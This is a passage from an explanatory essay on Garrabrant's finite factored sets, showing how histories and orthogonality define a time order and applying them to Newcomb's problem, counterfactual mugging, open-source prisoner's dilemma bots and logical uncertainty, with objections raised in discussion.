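The graph marks → average → typed figure implies the first independence but not the second. Drawing arrows from the marks to both the average and the typed figure gives the second but not the first. No graph gives exactly the right independences, because d-separation obeys the *intersection axiom*: if the average separates the marks from the typed figure, and the marks separate the average from the typed figure, then the typed figure has no connection to either. Probabilities can break this rule when some combinations of values are impossible, such as marks of 50 and 60 with an average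 of 70. Some combinations are always impossible when one variable is a function of another, unless the first variable never varies.

Newcomb's problem has the same pattern. The detailed act corresponds to the marks, the coarse act to the average, and a fallible forecast to the clerk's figure.

*D-separation*, with a capital D, is an older test for graphs in which some nodes are functions of their parents. Garrabrant and colleagues report that it doesn't cover this example either. Mayer (2024) explains in *A Theory of Structural Independence* that D-separation doesn't depend on which function determines a node.

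### Worlds built from factors

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) replaces the graph with a set of possible worlds. A variable is a question about these worlds that sorts them into groups by their answer. Two questions that sort the worlds the same way count as the same variable.

A *factorization* is a set of questions, called *factors*, such that each combination of answers fits exactly one world. If the worlds are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the questions "small or large?" and "even or odd?" form a factorization. The answers "large" and "even", for example, fit only 2. A *finite factored set* is a finite set of worlds together with a factorization. The factors work like independent sources of randomness that determine everything else.

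The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. The history of "is the number in the middle (1 or 2) or at an end (0 or 3)?" contains both factors, because neither fixes the answer on its own.

If two different sets of factors each fix a variable, the factors they share also fix it, so the variable cannot have two different smallest sets. Suppose the sets C and D each fix the variable, and two worlds v and w agree on the shared factors. Every combination of answers is a world, so some world u agrees with v on C and with w on all the other factors. The variable has the same value in u as in v, because they agree on C. Since v and w agree on the shared factors, u also agrees with w on all of D, so the variable has the same value in w.

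The other definitions follow from histories:

- X is *before* Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history. It is *strictly* before Y if Y's history also contains at least one more.
- X and Y are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.

Orthogonal variables are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Garrabrant also proved the converse, that variables independent under every such distribution must be orthogonal. Both results extend to conditional independence, where they serve the same purpose as d-separation in graphs.

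Variables that aren't orthogonal can still be independent by coincidence. If we toss two fair coins, learning how the first landed doesn't change the probability that they match, even though both facts depend on the first coin. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the coins match 51% of the time when the first lands heads and 49% of the time when it lands tails.

In his talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant compared a history to the past light cone of an event in relativity, which contains everything that could have influenced the event. His example was the Game of Life, in which a fixed rule determines whether each cell of a grid is alive or dead at each step. If the factors are the starting states of the cells, a cell's state after one step depends on nine of them, and its state after two steps depends on 25, including those nine. So the definition puts the two steps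 in the usual order.

It also puts coarse and detailed versions in the order that Garrabrant wanted. Any factors that fix the detailed version also fix the coarse one, so the coarse version is never later than the detailed one. The puzzle about swapping two copies also disappears, because both copies sort the worlds in the same way and so are one variable. Garrabrant told Filan that there is "nothing real about the variables beyond their information content", so it makes no sense to ask which of two identical copies something depends on.

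Replacing the graph with a factored set loses little. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any acyclic causal graph into a factored set. Two nodes are d-separated in the graph exactly when they are orthogonal in the factored set, and one node is an ancestor of another exactly when the first is strictly before the second.

### A small Newcomb model

Here is an illustration with three made-up factors, each with two possible values:

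- the agent's *disposition*, to take one box or two;
- the *hand* the agent will use, left or right;
- the predictor's *error*, which is whether the forecast will be wrong.

There are eight worlds, one for each combination. The coarse act is whatever the disposition dictates, and the detailed act also includes which hand the agent uses. The predictor examines the disposition and fills the box after forecasting one-boxing. For a perfect predictor we leave out the error factor, which leaves four worlds. The histories are:

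| Variable | Perfect predictor | Fallible predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse act | Disposition | Disposition |
| Contents of the box | Disposition | Disposition, error |
| Detailed act | Disposition, hand | Disposition, hand |

With a perfect predictor, the contents of the box come strictly before the detailed act, as they do in physical time. The contents and the coarse act have the same history, so each is before the other, though not strictly. They also divide the worlds in the same way, so they count as one variable.

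This removes the contradiction in saying that the choice comes both before and after the filling. The coarse act comes before the filling or at the same time, and the filling comes before the detailed act. A chain of variables, each strictly earlier than the next, cannot lead back to its start, because a history would then have to be larger than itself.

Garrabrant had hoped that the coarse act would come before the filling, but here the two come at the same point in the order. Garrabrant told Filan that with a perfect predictor and an opaque box, one "variable-ish thing", what the agent does, influences both how the boxes are filled and the choice. On this view, the ordinary problem only seems to contain a loop, because logical order and physical order run in opposite directions. The single variable resembles Yudkowsky's node for the output of a computation.

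If the predictor can make mistakes, however rarely, the coarse act comes strictly before the contents of the box, as Garrabrant wanted. But the contents no longer come before the detailed act, because their history includes the predictor's error, and no amount of detail about the agent's hands reveals whether the predictor made a mistake. So neither the contents nor the detailed act comes before the other, even if the predictor filled the box a day earlier.

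Garrabrant accepts a similar result for an agent's expectations. If a model only noisily approximates what happens, it isn't before the outcome in this sense. He suggests ignoring small errors in a high-level description, as we do when we treat two calculators as perfectly reliable. This would restore the order, but only by treating a 99% accurate predictor as perfect.

#### Order under an assumption

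Garrabrant also defines *conditional time*, which compares histories within a subset of the worlds. The history of X given an event E is the smallest set of factors that both determines X in the worlds where E is true and contains no factor that E ties to a factor outside the set.

The second condition matters if we learn, for example, that the box is full. In our model, the box is full if the agent is a one-boxer and the predictor was right, or if the agent is a two-boxer and the predictor was wrong. Once we know the box is full, the agent's disposition and the predictor's error can no longer vary separately, so the history of the coarse act given a full box contains both.

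Suppose instead that the forecast is right. The error factor then has only one value and drops out, so the contents again come strictly before the detailed act. The same is true if we assume the forecast is wrong, but not if we make no assumption about whether it is right.

Garrabrant suggests that conditional time could help when time seems to flow in different directions under different assumptions, and might flatten some causal loops. But he isn't sure that the notion has any important philosophical meaning.

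### Where do the factors come from?

The order depends on which factorization we use, and a set of eight worlds has 1,681 factorizations. Suppose we keep the hand and the error as factors but replace the disposition with the contents of the box. Each combination of values still fits exactly one world. The history of the contents now includes only the contents, while the history of the coarse act includes both the contents and the error. So the filling comes strictly before even the coarse act.

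This second factorization suits the earlier common-cause example, in which the predictor reads dispositions perfectly and its predictions fail only because agents occasionally act against their dispositions.

Statistics can sometimes show which factorization is right. Let X and Y be two yes-or-no variables, and let M record whether they match. Garrabrant proved that if X is orthogonal to M, and M isn't constant, then X is strictly before Y:

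1. Y and M together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of M.
2. X and M share no factors, so all of X's history is in Y's history.
3. By the same argument, all of M's history is in Y's history.
4. M varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's.

In practice, we would infer that X and M are orthogonal if they were independent in the data. The standard methods for causal graphs can't find an order from data on only two variables, because they leave out M.

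Let X be the choice in Newcomb's problem, Y the forecast, and M whether the forecast is right. In the usual version, the predictor is right 99% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, so X and M are independent. By Garrabrant's rule, the choice comes strictly before the forecast.

But suppose that 60% of people are disposed to one-box and that the forecast is wrong only when an agent slips, which happens 1% of the time. The forecast is then wrong for about 0.7% of one-boxers and 1.5% of two-boxers. M is now independent of the forecast instead of the choice, so the rule puts the forecast first. The order therefore depends on whether the predictor is equally accurate for both groups, a detail that seems harmless.

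This makes me doubt that the order has much to do with what an agent can influence. In both versions, a predictor reads the agent's disposition and fills a box, and then the agent chooses. The versions differ only in whether the predictor or the agent makes the mistakes.

#### The envelopes

A commenter on the talk, cousin_it, raised a similar doubt. Alice knows the numbers in three envelopes, and Bob knows the numbers in ten, including Alice's three. By Garrabrant's definition, Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's, whether Alice looked first and told Bob, Bob looked first and told Alice, or they looked separately. The commenter concluded that "before" seems to mean only that something depends on fewer basic facts.

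Paul Christiano replied that if Alice could misread a number in any possible world, her knowledge would have a factor of its own and would no longer come before Bob's. If she can't misread any, nobody can change what she knows without changing what is in the envelopes. On this view, Alice's knowledge is just the three numbers, which seem to come before the ten. Garrabrant largely agreed and said this may be the main difference between his theory of time and Pearl's.

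The commenter then gave Alice an extra envelope containing a number that Bob never sees. Her knowledge no longer comes before Bob's, but it does again if she later forgets the number, as if forgetting had taken her back in time. Garrabrant answered that what Alice knows after forgetting is a new, coarser variable, which may have a different place in the order.

These answers are consistent, but they make "before" a relation between pieces of information rather than between events. When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from such a relation, Garrabrant said he had no great answer, "which isn't a great sign". He first suggested that people are more likely to know X without knowing Y than to know Y without knowing X.

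### Changing the choice

To decide how many boxes to take, an agent needs to know what would change if it chose differently, and it can't learn that from an order of events. In a factored set, we can take a world, change the values of some factors, and leave the rest alone. The result is always a world, because every combination of values is one. A variable is *counterfactable* if its value fixes every factor in its history, so there is only one way to change it to a given value.

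If the predictor makes the mistakes, the coarse act is counterfactable, since its history contains only the disposition. Changing the act from one-boxing to two-boxing changes both the disposition and the forecast, so one-boxing is better.

If the agent makes the slips, the history of the coarse act includes both the contents of the box and the slip. There are then two ways to turn a one-boxer with a full box into a two-boxer. We can empty the box and keep the agent true to their disposition, or we can add a slip and leave the box full. People who defend one-boxing have the first change in mind, and people who defend two-boxing have the second.

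Garrabrant says that counterfactuals seem ill-defined when a variable isn't detailed enough to specify all the effects of changing it. This fits the disagreement over Newcomb's problem well but doesn't resolve it, because a two-boxer can insist that the agent always has a slip factor, if only because somebody could grab the agent's hand.

### What counts as observing?

Garrabrant also uses factored sets to define when an agent can rely on something it sees. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W everything the agent cares about. Then A *observes* E if two conditions hold:

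1. A is orthogonal to whether E happens.
2. Given that E doesn't happen, A is orthogonal to W.

The agent can then safely assume that E happens. Its choice doesn't affect whether E happens, and if E doesn't happen, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. For example, let A be whether somebody takes an umbrella if they see rain. This choice doesn't affect the weather and doesn't matter on dry days, so the person observes the rain.

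In transparent Newcomb, let A be whether the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box. The predictor decides whether to fill the box based on A, so A and the box's contents share a factor and the first condition fails. By this definition, an agent looking at the million doesn't *observe* that the box is full, which gives an updateless agent a reason not to treat the full box as settled.

The second condition fails in *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for some money, and on heads it pays the agent a larger sum if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent's choice doesn't affect the coin, but it does affect whether the predictor pays on heads, so an agent who sees tails can't ignore the worlds where the coin lands heads.

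However, the first condition seems too strong. Garrabrant explains it as meaning that the choice can't affect E, but two variables can share a factor without either affecting the other. In the smoking-gene story, suppose a test shows that someone doesn't have the gene. Smoking can't change whether they have it, but the gene influences the choice, so the two share a factor. By the definition, then, the person doesn't observe the test result.

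The definition also doesn't remove the loop from the original transparent Newcomb problem, where the predictor must forecast the act itself. Garrabrant told Filan that separate levels of detail are most needed when an agent can see or simulate a prediction of itself. The prediction is then part of the agent's computation, so it can't contain every detail of that computation, though it can contain a summary. But leaving out detail doesn't help with the contrarian, because even a summary must include the predicted act, and the contrarian does the opposite.

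### Expected consequences

Garrabrant presents these applications as "much more speculative than the rest of the paper", and warns that some may be dead ends. On the loop between a choice and its consequences, the 2021 paper says only that factored sets may provide the tools to straighten it out. The move in Go shows how this could work. Suppose there are three factors:

- whether the position is winning or losing;
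- which of two equally good moves the player prefers;
- how the opponent will reply.

If both players play well enough, who wins depends only on the first factor. The player's move depends on the first two, since the player moves differently in losing positions, and the final arrangement of the stones depends on all three. So the coarse result (who wins) comes strictly before the move, which comes strictly before the detailed result (the final arrangement). The player's expectation of who will win matches the coarse result in every world, so the two are the same variable, and the player can base a move on that expectation without creating a loop.

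This works because the player is never wrong about who will win. If they could misjudge the position, their expectation would have a factor of its own and would no longer be a coarse version of the result. But then there would be no loop, because a fallible expectation is an earlier event that influences the move. So Garrabrant's method is needed only for expectations that can't be wrong, which excludes most real ones.

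### Proofs as coarse facts

The open-source prisoner's dilemma is harder to model, because it is a theorem that two FairBots cooperate. If the theorem is true in every world, it never varies, so its history is empty. It is then before everything but also orthogonal to everything, so it can't explain why either program cooperates.

We can get around this by letting the programs vary. Suppose each player submits either FairBot or DefectBot, and let the two submissions be factors. Both programs cooperate if both are FairBots, and both defect otherwise. The two moves always match, so they are one variable, and a loop has no pair of moves to connect. If each computer also has a factor for the order in which it tries proofs, the shared outcome comes strictly before the full record of either run. This is close to what Garrabrant suggested. But the factors in the outcome's history are the two submitted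 programs, which influence both moves by ordinary causation anyway.

Giving the proof itself a place in the order would require worlds that differ in which mathematical statements are true. An agent can be uncertain about a statement it hasn't worked out, so we could try to infer an order of logical facts from its probabilities. Garrabrant considered this soon after he and others developed *logical induction* (2016), a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He now thinks causal graphs could never have worked for this, because too many of the variables are functions of one another. Factored sets seem to him much closer to working, but still far from ready.

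One obstacle appears with only four equally likely outcomes. Suppose an agent gives each of two unrelated statements a probability of 1/2, and consider three questions:

- Is the first statement true?
- Is the second statement true?
- Do they have the same truth value?

Any two of these questions are independent, but the answers to any two determine the answer to the third. If each pair were independent because its questions shared no factors, the first question would share no factor with the second or the third. But the second and third together determine the answer to the first, so the first must share a factor with at least one of them. No factored set can therefore account for all three independences.

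The same problem arises outside mathematics. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that exactly half of all people are above the median height and exactly half are above the median age. Whether a person is above the median height is then independent of whether they are on the same side of both medians, even if height and age are correlated. The same is true of whether they are above the median age. By Garrabrant's rule, each of these two facts about a person would come strictly before the other. The rule also fails in Newcomb's problem if exactly half of the players one-box and the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers.

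Garrabrant replied that his theory, like Pearl's, treats such special probabilities as coincidences and ignores them. That is reasonable for measurements of people, where a probability is rarely exactly 1/2, but less so for an agent reasoning about mathematics, which may often have no grounds for favoring either answer. Filan took the objection further, arguing that a computer can output only countably many probabilities, so a theory that ignores every special value might ignore all the probabilities a computer could assign.

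Garrabrant suggests fixing this by adding symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that two factors are interchangeable, so that equal probabilities would no longer be coincidences. But independence could then come from symmetries as well as from separate factors, and the theorem connecting independence with orthogonality would no longer hold in its present form.

Later work has developed other parts of the theory. The 2021 paper covers only finite sets of worlds, but arithmetic has infinitely many statements. Mayer extends histories and the main theorem to infinite families of independent variables, and uses them to find a causal direction in a toy model. Garrabrant and colleagues return to agents only at the end of the 2024 paper, where they suggest that the theory may help us understand systems whose actions are caused by their own model of the consequences.
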